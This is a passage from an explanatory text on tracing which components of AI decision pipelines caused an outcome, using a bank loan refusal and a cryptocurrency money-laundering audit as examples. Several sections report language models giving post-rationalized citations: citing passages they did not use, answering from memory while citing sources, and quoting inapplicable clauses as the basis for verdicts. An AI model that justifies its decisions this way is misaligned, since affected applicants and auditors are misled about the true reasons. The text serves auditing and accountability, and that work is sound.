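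Shapley values avoid this by averaging what each component adds over every order in which the components could be switched on. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of refusal when the components in group *S* run and stand-ins replace the rest. In the loan case, *v* is 1 if the group includes the tool, the search and the language model, and 0 otherwise. The refusal appears when the last of those three joins. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The credit model and the reviewer change nothing wherever they join, so their values are 0.

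If the language model sometimes gives a different answer, *v* can lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier replay example, the model recommended refusal in 47 of 50 runs. If it never recommends refusal when any of the three components is off, the total to divide is 0.94, and each component gets about 0.31.

Shah tested this way of dividing credit on an artificial process that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The correct total was 0.91. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step.

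The equal credit shares in the loan case add little to the but-for results, because they follow from the refusal needing all three components. Chaughule and colleagues warn against presenting such consequences of a pipeline's design as findings. Credit shares are more informative when components vary from run to run, cancel each other out or interact in ways that nobody can infer from the design.

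The shares also depend on how the bank counts components. If it treated finding the accounts and adding up the payments as two components, with the declared income as the stand-in for both, each of the four components would get 1/4. The income tool's combined share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although the decision itself had not changed.

Only the income figure was wrong, so the outputs are not equally at fault even though they received equal credit for the refusal. Someone contesting the refusal needs to know which outputs affected the decision and which one was wrong.

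### Choosing the stand-ins and the components

The reviewer's credit of 0 depends on the assumption that the recommendation would take effect without a reviewer. The bank could reasonably assume something else.

| What happens without this reviewer | Credit of tool, search and language model | Credit of reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation takes effect | 1/3 each | 0 |
| A careful reviewer finds the missing account and approves the loan | 1/4 each | 1/4 |
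| Nobody can approve the loan, so the bank refuses it | 1/4 each | −3/4 |

Replacing the real reviewer with a careful one is a useful way to test whether proper human review would have changed the outcome. Under this test, the real reviewer is a but-for cause of the refusal. In the last row, the reviewer's credit for the refusal is negative because having a reviewer makes approval possible. The credits add up to 0 because the bank refuses the loan whether all the components are running or all are off.

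The tool's credit can disappear in the same way. If the tool's stand-in were "no verified income" instead of the declared €2,600, the policy would still require refusal. The search and the language model would then each get half the credit, and the explanation would leave out the missed account.

Shah instead replaces the language model's answer with a new answer from the same model to the same input. Given the replay figures above, the new answer would usually be another refusal, so the replacement would rarely help the applicant. It shows whether the original answer was a fluke, while the stand-in that gives no recommendation shows whether the refusal depended on the language model at all.

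Chaughule and colleagues therefore choose their stand-ins before calculating anything, state them with each result and check how much other choices would change it. A bank that chose its stand-ins afterwards could pick the ones that gave the most convenient answer, as it could with reference profiles.

A component missing from the list can't get credit, whichever stand-ins are used. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes software that handles problem payments. In one example, a payment goes through but the message confirming it is lost, so the software closes the case and the customer pays for goods that never arrive. An analysis that can alter only the software's actions will find the cause among those actions and can't identify the lost message as a cause.

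Sharma built 545 test cases with known causes, of which 365 had faults in message delivery. When the analysis considered only the software's actions, it attributed all 365 failures to the software, along with $114,383.40 in losses. Correcting the actions it identified recovered none of that money. Sharma notes that no experiment was needed to show that this analysis would never identify a faulty message, since messages weren't on its list of possible causes. The experiment measured how much the mistake cost in a simulated setting that used simple programmed procedures instead of language models. A bank that listed only the language model's steps would likewise blame the model for faults in its income tool.

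### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose the applicant's score had been 0.23, above the cutoff, and the bank had also found the ratio of 36.8%, so that both failed. Correcting only the income or only the score would still leave one failure, so neither failure would count as a cause of the refusal under the but-for test.

One remedy is to look for the smallest set of changes that together would reverse the outcome. In Sharma's 70 cases where either of two faults was enough to cause the outcome, repairing one message at a time never identified the cause, while searching for the smallest set of repairs that worked always did. For this applicant, one such set would contain the score and the income figure. The bank could then truthfully say that the income was wrong but correcting it alone would not change the decision.

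Philosophers and computer scientists have developed a more general test, called actual causation. Chaughule and colleagues use a 2005 version by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which lets the analyst change other components before applying the but-for test. Here, the analyst could first set the score to a pass. Correcting the income would then reverse the refusal, so the tool counts as a cause. A second condition keeps the test from counting a component that played no part in the decision. With the candidate component's actual output in place, the outcome must stay the same when the analyst makes only some of the changes, or holds intermediate results at their recorded values.

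Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things the analyst must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one vote matters, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the loan example with two sufficient causes, the credit model, tool, search and language model would each have a responsibility of 1/2.

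Shapley values would divide responsibility for the same refusal very differently. The failed score is enough by itself to cause the refusal, whereas the other route to refusal needs three components together, so the credit model would get 3/4 and the other three 1/12 each. An applicant who saw only these figures might think the income error trivial, even though they would need to correct it to get the loan.

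Responsibility in this sense is also separate from moral blame. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor whose treatment kills a patient may have a responsibility of 1 for the death but deserve no blame if they could not have known about the side effect. A bank reviewer who had six seconds and no list of accounts might make a similar defence, but the bank that set up the review could not.

Halpern later proposed a stricter definition that lets the analyst hold other things at their actual values but not change them. If the score and the income error were each enough for a refusal, then under this definition the two together are a cause, and each is only part of that cause. This is close to what the bank should tell the applicant. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition is right, and judges them by whether they are useful.

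Holding things at their actual values helps most when one cause prevents another from operating, which is called preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. The but-for test finds no cause, because a man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one. SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit.

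The bank never looked at Alice's credit, so her credit cannot have caused her rejection. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check and changes only her gender, the bank grants the loan. Improving her credit changes nothing, whatever the analyst holds fixed. Gender is therefore the actual cause. A notice that also listed bad credit would give Alice a plausible reason that had nothing to do with her rejection, and might hide unlawful discrimination.

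Searching for actual causes becomes slow in large systems because the number of combinations doubles with each variable. In Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmark, an exact search timed out at 17 variables. Their method, which samples combinations and gives each candidate a graded score, identified the right cause 85% of the time with 89 variables. The loan pipeline has five components, each either running or switched off, so the bank could try all 32 combinations.

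### Direct and mediated effects

The example attributes none of the refusal to the credit model, partly because it assumes that the language model never saw the score. In many pipelines, a fixed rule and a language model both read the score. The score can then affect the decision directly, through the rule, or indirectly, by influencing the language model's recommendation.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, defines the two kinds of effect with an example from hiring. An applicant's sex might affect the decision directly, or indirectly through their qualifications. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated each man's application as a woman's but left his qualifications as they were. Outside a computer, nobody can observe the same application under both conditions, so researchers need further assumptions to estimate these effects.

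In a pipeline, the analyst can simply give the rule one score and the language model another. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be the probability of refusal when the rule reads score *a* and the language model reads score *b*. When the score rises from *s* to *s*′:

Direct effect = *Y*(*s*′, *s*) − *Y*(*s*, *s*)

Mediated effect = *Y*(*s*, *s*′) − *Y*(*s*, *s*)

Total effect = *Y*(*s*′, *s*′) − *Y*(*s*, *s*)

Suppose the bank's rule is to refuse any application with a score above 0.20, and the language model recommends refusal in 10% of runs when given a score of 0.10. The other figures in the table are also invented.

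| Score rises from 0.10 to | Refusals recommended at the new score | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the score still passes the cutoff, but it makes refusal much more likely. A bank that told this applicant "your score was acceptable" would leave out the main influence on the decision. In the second row, the direct and mediated effects add up to more than the total because either route alone is enough to cause a refusal. Chaughule and colleagues report all three figures for this reason.

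### The audit of a money-laundering pipeline

In the cryptocurrency pipeline, one model first scores each Bitcoin transaction for risk, and another scores the wallets linked to it. A language model gathers evidence, and another component retrieves legal clauses. A second language model, the judge, reads the file, gives a verdict and cites clauses. A gate cancels the judge's flag if the clauses do not support it. Finally, a fixed rule, the override, flags the transaction anyway if a linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

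Chaughule and colleagues ran the pipeline on 120 cases from a public dataset. Eighty were lawful transactions, and the other 40 involved wallets labelled illicit, though only eight of those 40 transactions were illicit themselves. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The stand-in for the judge abstained, the stand-in for the gate let every verdict through, and the stand-in for the override never fired.

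On average, the full pipeline flagged a case with a probability of 0.587. The table shows how the components shared the credit.

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 0.554 | 0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful transactions | 0.444 | 0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 linked to illicit wallets | 0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The override accounted for about 94% of the total. The judge's flags were all false alarms on transactions from the lawful group, and the gate's credit is negative because it cancelled most of them. Someone reading the judge's verdict and legal citations would learn little about why the pipeline flagged a transaction.

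The override was not a good reason for suspicion either. In a separate test on 74 later transactions, every flag came from the override, and it did little better than chance, flagging 12 of 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of 48 lawful ones (38%). Finding the component that made the decision also shows which one needs to be justified.

**Truncated prompts.** In the first runs of the audit, nobody had set how much text the judge could take in, so the server cut off long prompts without warning. When the researchers reran the 120 cases with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the judge returned a verdict every time. With a limit of about 4,000, it returned no verdict in 70% of cases. Its credit was then indistinguishable from zero, and the gate's credit changed from −0.087 to 0.095.

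An auditor who saw only the runs with shortened prompts might have concluded that the judge had read the evidence and found nothing suspicious. A decision record should therefore show how much of the prompt the model received. The bank's record includes the full text sent to the language model, but that would not show whether the server later cut it.

**Injected risk scores.** Chaughule and colleagues tested whether the judge relied on the evidence or on the transaction's risk score by giving it identical files with a score of either 0.10 or 0.90. They used 76 files and four open models. On real Bitcoin transactions with the pipeline's own prompt, all four models flagged every file at 0.90 and none at 0.10.

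That prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk level based on the score, so the models were partly following instructions. With a more neutral prompt that called the score an uncertain estimate, the difference in flag rates fell to 57 percentage points for Llama 8B and 13 for a small Qwen model, but stayed at 100 for the much larger Llama 70B. It was 0 for a larger Qwen model only because that model never flagged anything.

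The dataset hides what its features mean, so a model has little evidence besides the score. Chaughule and colleagues also wrote cases with readable facts, such as how money moved between accounts. When the score contradicted those facts, Llama 8B with the original prompt still followed the score in 96% of runs. Llama 70B did so in 16%, which shows that the larger model could use clear evidence when it had some.

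In the full pipeline, however, changing the score shown to the judge, Llama 8B, moved the probability of a final flag by only 0.037, because the gate cancelled most of the judge's flags and the override decided the rest. The judge therefore had little effect on the final decision, even though it was easy to influence.

Hiding the score from the judge did not make the judge independent of it, because the component that gathered the evidence had seen the score and searched differently for high-scoring and low-scoring transactions. A simple test using structural features of the file, such as the number of wallet lookups, could tell which of two lawful transactions had the higher score band about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A bank that hides a score from its reviewer could have the same problem if the software that prepares the file has already used the score.

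The researchers then kept the facts of the readable cases and replaced the legal clauses with ones that did not apply. With the score hidden, Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the cases that broke the rules, compared with 100% when the clauses were correct. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong clauses, it quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as the basis for its verdict. The pipeline's citation check accepted every such quotation because it tested only whether the text existed. Of the models tested, only the larger Qwen model with the neutral prompt depended heavily on the clauses. Its flag rate fell from 99% to 41% when they were replaced.

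These results come mainly from one pipeline and from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models might use the evidence and clauses more reliably, but a better judge would still have little influence if the override decided most cases. The figures for illicit transactions are uncertain because only eight of the 120 transactions were illicit. The audit also did not test whether someone whose payment was blocked could understand a table of component credits or use it to contest the decision.

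Chaughule and colleagues found a similar arrangement in RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is. The released code assigns the same final label whatever the grade. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses. That test used a small sample and a different language model from the original, but the finding about the label doesn't depend on it because it comes from the code.

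### When one component acts before another

Preemption can make Shapley credit and actual causation give different results for the same decision. Chaughule and colleagues show this by changing their override so that, as well as adding flags, it clears any flag that has passed the gate if every linked wallet scores below 0.50.

In eight case-model pairs, the judge raised a flag and the gate cancelled it before the new rule could act. Under actual causation, the rule has no responsibility for clearing the transaction because it did nothing. However, its Shapley credit for a flag is −1/6, which means it counts as having helped prevent one.

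The difference arises because the Shapley calculation averages over all six orders in which the three components can join. In one order, the judge joins first, the new rule second and the gate last. The judge raises a flag and the rule clears it, a change of −1. In the other five orders, there is no flag to clear when the rule joins, so the change is 0. The rule's average change is therefore −1/6.

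The new rule does reduce the gate's responsibility for clearing the transaction, from 1 to 1/2. Without the rule, switching off the gate would have been enough to let the flag through. With the rule as a backup, the analyst must switch off the rule before the gate makes a difference.

Actual causation describes what happened in one case, while Shapley credit describes what the components contribute across different arrangements of the pipeline. A person asking why the bank refused them should be told the actual cause. A bank deciding whether it can safely remove a check needs to know about backup checks that did not act. The applicant may need to know about them too, because successfully disputing the first reason helps little if a second rule would lead to the same refusal.

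### Chains of models owned by different companies

Sometimes a score decides the outcome, but another company calculated part of it. A bank's attribution might list "credit agency score" as the main reason, from which the applicant learns almost nothing. Rerunning the whole chain would require access to every company's model, which companies usually keep secret.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, propose passing the attribution back through the chain. Their method, G-DeepSHAP, lets each company explain its own model and share only the resulting contributions. The bank first calculates how much the agency's score contributed to its own model's output. The agency then divides that amount among the features behind its score:

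Feature's contribution to the bank's output = bank's contribution for the score × (feature's contribution to the score ÷ difference in score)

The difference is between the applicant's score and that of a reference profile. Suppose the applicant's agency score is 40 points below the reference, and the bank's model attributes 0.06 of their estimated risk to this. If late payments account for 30 of the 40 points and a short history for 10, the 0.06 is divided in the same proportion, with 0.045 for the late payments and 0.015 for the short history. When there are many reference profiles, the companies repeat the calculation for each one and average the results.

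Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated lending chain. A fraud model and a credit model each produced a score, and a bank's model combined the scores with other information to predict repayment. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), describes the data as real homeowners' anonymised applications for credit secured on their homes, with a record of whether they repaid within two years.

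Explaining only the bank's model showed that the fraud and credit scores were very important. Passing the attributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since their last late payment. An applicant could check either fact against their own records.

The researchers then removed the five features, out of 22, that each method ranked highest and measured how the bank's prediction changed. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods with access to all three models and was several orders of magnitude faster.

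The method requires every company to take part and to use the same reference profiles. If the bank compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed and the agency compares them with the average consumer, the contributions cannot be combined correctly. In the test, the researchers divided one dataset among three imaginary companies, so they did not need real ones to cooperate. The companies would also have to trust each other's figures. A bank can check that the agency's contributions add up, but the agency could hide a postcode's influence by assigning the postcode's share to another feature, which would leave the total unchanged.

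The contributions are also approximate unless every model in the chain is a simple weighted sum, and even then they can omit a reason. Suppose late payments lower the agency score by 30 points and a long credit history raises it by 30. The score then equals the reference score, so the method gives both features a contribution of zero. Averaging over many reference profiles reduces the effect of such exact matches.

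Chen and colleagues say that exact methods or readable models may be better for high-stakes decisions, but that neither is feasible in many chains of secret models. Their method would still have helped someone like OQ, whose lender generally could not know how the credit agency calculated her score. The method would not help the applicant in the loan case, because it passes contributions only through models that calculate with numbers. The retrieved clause, the language model's recommendation and the reviewer's confirmation are all outside such a chain.

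## Explaining the part played by retrieved documents

The bank refused the loan under a clause that the language model received from a search. The but-for test treated that search as one component with one output. But a search usually returns several passages and leaves out many more, and the model then cites some of the passages it received. An error at any of these steps can cause a letter that cites "lending policy, clause 7.3" to mislead the applicant.

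### From the query to the citation

Lending policies can be long. One policy for company loans at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes, and refers to 38 other documents (Voboril, 2026, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*).

In the loan pipeline, the language model writes a query such as "maximum repayment for a personal loan". The search ranks the policy's passages and puts the top few into the prompt, sometimes shortening them to fit. The model then writes its recommendation and adds a citation. Other systems write the answer first and then look for a document to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a citation added this way cannot reflect how the model reached its answer.

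| Step | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The query names the wrong type of loan | The exact query |
| Ranking | A relevant clause uses different words and ranks low | The index version, the search settings and the ranked list |
| Cutoff | The relevant clause comes sixth and the software keeps five | The number kept and the passages just below the cutoff |
| Prompt | The software cuts off the end of a clause, including an exception | The text the model received, with each document's version and the dates when it applied |
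| Citation | The citation points to a passage the model did not use | The passage cited, the sentence it is meant to support, and whether the model or a later search added it |

In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) tested the search in a prototype for assessing credit risk, using 28 questions about a lending policy. The best search method ranked the right section in the top five for all 28 questions and first for 26, so keeping only the top passage would have lost the right section twice. The questions covered nine sections, and the search could do worse on a policy as large as Erste Bank's.

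In Voboril's prototype, a language model reads every paragraph of the policy in advance and turns the relevant ones into rules, each stored with its paragraph number. The prototype then checks each application against all 36 rules, one at a time. This takes 36 model runs per application, but it avoids searching for rules at decision time, so a badly worded query can't cause one to be missed. On 11 real applications from companies, the prototype found 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions (permitted departures from the policy that staff must document), but it also raised false alarms.

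### Missing and outdated clauses

Suppose clause 7.6 of the bank's policy raises the limit to 40% for people who have worked for the same employer for ten years, and the applicant has. Even when calculated from the wrong income, their ratio of 36.8% would pass. If the search misses clause 7.6, the model will apply clause 7.3 correctly and cite it accurately, but the citation won't show that an exception was missed. The bank could reduce this risk by running a second search before each refusal to look for exceptions to the clause it is about to apply.

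*A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models* (2024) offers a way to explain why a search missed a document. The method looks for words that would have put the document among the top results if added to it. If clause 7.6 uses "debt service" and the query used "repayment", adding "repayment" to the clause might have brought it into the results. This explanation would help the bank repair its search, but the applicant mainly needs to know that the exception exists.

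Showing the model more of each passage does not make up for passages the search missed. In a test of a small research agent, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) increased the text shown from each source from 400 to 1,500 characters. The share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%, but the agent still cited only about 40% of the evidence it needed because its search had missed relevant material.

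A search can also return a clause that no longer applies. If the bank had raised its limit to 40% on 5 May, the index of 1 May would still have contained the 35% limit when the applicant applied on 12 May. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real changes in medical guidance, law, software and the rules of online platforms. When they added an outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly without it, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. The much more capable GPT-5.5 no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly. A bank's model is even more vulnerable, because its training cannot supply the bank's current limit.

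In 50 of these cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the outdated document the same and changed only the date of the question. Dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A bank should therefore not rely on a date in the document's title. It can instead write the end date into the clause, or remove expired clauses from the live index and keep a copy for replays.

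### Five claims behind a citation

A person who reads "clause 7.3" in a refusal letter may interpret it in any of five ways, and each interpretation needs its own check.

| Claim | How the bank can check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists | Compare the quotation with the policy | The model invents a clause |
| The search retrieved it | Look at the stored search results | The model quotes a rule it learned in training |
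| It supports the statement | Read the clause beside the sentence that cites it | The clause sets a limit of 35% and the letter gives 30% |
| It applies to this person | Check the clause's dates, the type of loan and any exceptions | Clause 7.6 gives this applicant a higher limit |
| It changed the decision | Run the case again without the clause, or with a different limit | The applicant's score had failed too |

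Passing one check can create false confidence about the others. In the cryptocurrency audit, inapplicable clauses passed the citation check because it tested only whether the text existed. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that research agents can cite working links to on-topic sources that do not support their claims.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. They call a citation "post-rationalized" if the model answered from memory and then found a passage that agreed. Their definition does not cover whether a rule applies to a particular person. This hardly matters for questions like "What is the capital of Germany?" but is crucial for a loan. The definition also concerns what caused the statement, not what caused the decision. A model could faithfully cite clause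 7.3 for the sentence "the limit is 35%" even if the bank would have refused the loan anyway.

Even a capable model can have trouble identifying which information applies. Voboril's prototype, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did not flag that a new loan lacked covenants (conditions the borrower must follow). The file listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not identify which loan they belonged to.

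### Measuring influence by removing passages

A passage can influence an answer without supporting it, for example if the model misreads it. Checking for support will not find that passage, so measuring influence requires an experiment. The simplest is to leave out one passage at a time. If *v*(*N*) is the probability of a refusal when the model receives all the passages *N*, then:

Effect of passage *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

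This takes a run for every passage, which becomes slow when the passages are single sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from fewer runs. Their method resembles LIME, but removes random sets of sentences instead of altering features. It calculates how likely the model is to give its original answer after each removal, then fits a weighted sum to the results by minimising

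Σ (*gⱼ* − *b* − *w* · *mⱼ*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖₁

Here *mⱼ* has a 1 for each sentence kept in run *j* and a 0 for each one removed, and *gⱼ* is the log-odds of the original answer in that run. The fit determines the constant *b* and the weights *w*. As in LIME, the last term pushes weights to zero, with strength *λ*. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leaving out one sentence at a time and methods based on the model's attention weights or on similar wording. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

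A bank should apply the method to the word "refuse" and not to the whole recommendation, since a passage may change the wording without changing the outcome. The method requires the model's probabilities, which companies that rent out models often do not provide. Without them, the bank would have to run each version many times and count the refusals.

### Two clauses with the same limit

Suppose the policy states the 35% limit in clause 7.3 and repeats it in a summary at the end, and the search returns both. If the bank removes only one of these passages, the model finds the limit in the other and still recommends refusal. Each passage therefore has a measured effect of zero, although the model would recommend approval if the bank removed both.

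Shapley values avoid this result. Whichever passage is added first changes the outcome from approval to refusal, and the second changes nothing, so each passage gets 1/2 when averaged over both orders. A weighted sum fitted to all four combinations of the passages, without ContextCite's log-odds and penalty, also gives each a weight of 1/2.

These methods also have a blind spot. In another policy, clause 7.3 might mention only "income", while clause 2.1 defines it as verified income. The refusal would then depend on both clauses, because without clause 2.1 the model would use the declared €2,600 and recommend approval.

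| Measure | Two copies of the limit | A limit and a definition, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one passage | 0 each | 1 each |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in the fitted sum | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

An applicant needs to know whether the refusal depends on both clauses together or whether the clauses are copies, so that either one is enough to support it. If the refusal needs both, the applicant can overturn it by showing that one does not apply. If the clauses are copies, the applicant has to show that neither applies. The Shapley values and fitted weights are identical in the two cases, so the bank should also keep the results of removing each clause individually.

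Repeated facts are a practical problem for these tests. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks parts of a page one at a time to find the part an answer depends on, and discards unclear cases. The procedure kept 78 of 115 questions (68%) when the fact appeared once, but only 11 of 30 (37%) when the fact also appeared elsewhere.

A model's memory of a document can act like another copy of it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some of the documents they later used as passages, and compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages' importance before and after training. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each method's two rankings had an agreement score of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this change as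 a failure, because the passages supported the answers just as well as before. But for someone asking what changed a decision, a low importance score for a clause may be correct, since the model might have refused even without being given the clause. That score wouldn't mean the clause was irrelevant to the case.

### Did the model use the passage it cited?

Wallat and colleagues tested whether planting words in a passage would affect a model's citations. They had Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from its answer into a passage that did not support the answer and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

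Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller Qwen model and added a control without the planted words. The control casts doubt on figures like the 55%, because a model may keep citing a passage that it already cited without those words. For relevant passages the model had not cited, the planted words attracted 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

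Three search agents built from the same Qwen model and rewarded for correct answers did no better. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not teach a model to cite the right source. But the planting test shows only that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. The model may have used the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers came from. They changed a figure, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the old figure instead of giving the new one was answering from memory, not from the passages. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

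These rates depend on the details of the test. The largest model's rate was 8.5% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 17.6% when they moved dates by more than a century. An earlier version of the test left the old dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

Automated checks rarely caught claims that came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved passages. Software that tests whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying them, and neither did ContextCite on the one model it was tested with. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed figure with and without the passages, but at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory.

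One Qwen model could give the right figure without any passages for 220 claims, and 13.2% of these came from memory in the test. For the 205 claims where it could not, the rate was 2.9%. A bank's own 35% limit is probably more like the second group, and so less likely to come from memory, unless it resembles a common rule of thumb in lending. The bank can check whether the model is using the retrieved limit by changing it to 45% in every retrieved passage. If the model still recommends refusal at a ratio of 36.8%, clause 7.3 is not the real reason for the recommendation.

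### Tests on decisions about people

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on factual questions and summaries. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to the loan case in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits under the policies of nine companies and agencies, and showed models three similar past cases with each request.

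Changing only the recorded outcomes of the past cases, from denied to approved, raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The same change raised the approval rate by 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 23 points for GPT-6 Luna. The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not follow the recorded outcomes. Telling DeepSeek to ignore past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points.

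The facts of the past cases also affected the decisions, even with the outcomes removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the strong cases made a borderline request look weak.

In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek refused in all six runs when the past cases were labelled "deny", and approved in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve". One recorded reason for approval cited the policy's rule on advertised amenities, which was identical in both conditions. That citation could pass the first four checks without mentioning the labels, which had changed the decision. A bank that retrieves past loan files should therefore test and record their influence, even when the recommendation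 cites only the policy.

The requests were invented, and they were chosen because they were difficult for DeepSeek, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary cases. Voboril used real loan applications but tested whether the model found policy problems and did not measure which passages influenced it.

### What the tests cost

With five retrieved passages, leaving out one at a time requires five altered prompts, and an exact Shapley calculation requires all 32 combinations of passages. If the bank runs each combination 50 times because the model's answers vary, it needs 1,600 runs. With 20 passages there are more than a million combinations, so the bank would have to sample them.

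Several shortcuts exist, but some don't measure a document's influence on the answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model rate how well each source supports each point in an answer and calculates Shapley values from the ratings. This is cheap, but it measures support rather than influence. Using a smaller model in place of the real one also saves money, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful results. Cluster Shapley, from *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), groups similar documents, which also lets a bank remove copies of a clause together.

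*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs required to estimate the effect of removing each token need not grow with the length of the prompt. For an allowed error of *ε*, the number grows in proportion to √log(1/*ε*)/*ε*, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The proof assumes that the model responds fairly smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations. Because the method estimates the effect of each removal separately, duplicate clauses would still appear to have no effect.

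A bank does not need a full attribution for every refusal. It can test the clause it cites by running the original case 50 times and a version with a different limit 50 times. It can save the methods that need more computation for disputed cases and for checking the pipeline as a whole.

### The policy clause in the loan letter

A letter to the applicant could describe the clause like this:

"We refused your application under clause 7.3 of our lending policy, as it stood on 12 May 2026. This clause requires us to refuse a loan if the monthly repayments exceed 35% of verified income. Your repayments would be €700, which is 36.8% of the €1,900 a month that our income check found. When we ran your case again without this clause, our AI system recommended approval."

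The bank can include the last sentence only if it has run that test. Otherwise, it should write only that the system cited clause 7.3, not that the clause caused the recommendation. If the limit also appears in the policy's summary, the bank has to remove both passages for the test and should tell the applicant that it did.

The letter should also mention exceptions that might apply, including any that the search missed: "Clause 7.6 allows repayments of up to 40% if you have worked for the same employer for ten years. If you have, please send us proof and we will review the decision." The applicant may know they meet this condition even if the bank's file doesn't show it.

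## Explaining tool calls and human review

An applicant who earns €2,600 a month and reads that the bank's income check found €1,900 will want to know how that happened. To answer, the bank has to examine the call to the income tool and explain why the reviewer did not catch the mistake.

### The parts of a tool call

The table divides the call into five parts.

| Part | In the loan case | What could be wrong |
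|---|---|---|
| Reason for the call | The bank's instructions require an income check | The model calls a tool it does not need, or skips one it does |
| Arguments (the values the model sends) | The applicant's identity, the period and the accounts to read | The wrong person, period or list of accounts |
| Answer | €1,900 | A wrong figure |
| Errors and missing data | One account unread, with no warning | An incomplete answer that looks complete |
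| Use | The model divides €700 by €1,900 | The model takes a weekly figure for a monthly one |

The tool call's arguments show where the mistake began. If the language model's call listed only two accounts, the tool carried out the call correctly. If the call listed all three and the tool read only two, the error is in the tool. The answer is €1,900 either way, but the bank would have to repair a different component in each case.

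An account can add nothing to the total because it received no income, the tool could not open it, or the tool had no record of it. The total alone looks the same in all three cases. A better tool would also return a list of the accounts it read and an error for each one it could not open.

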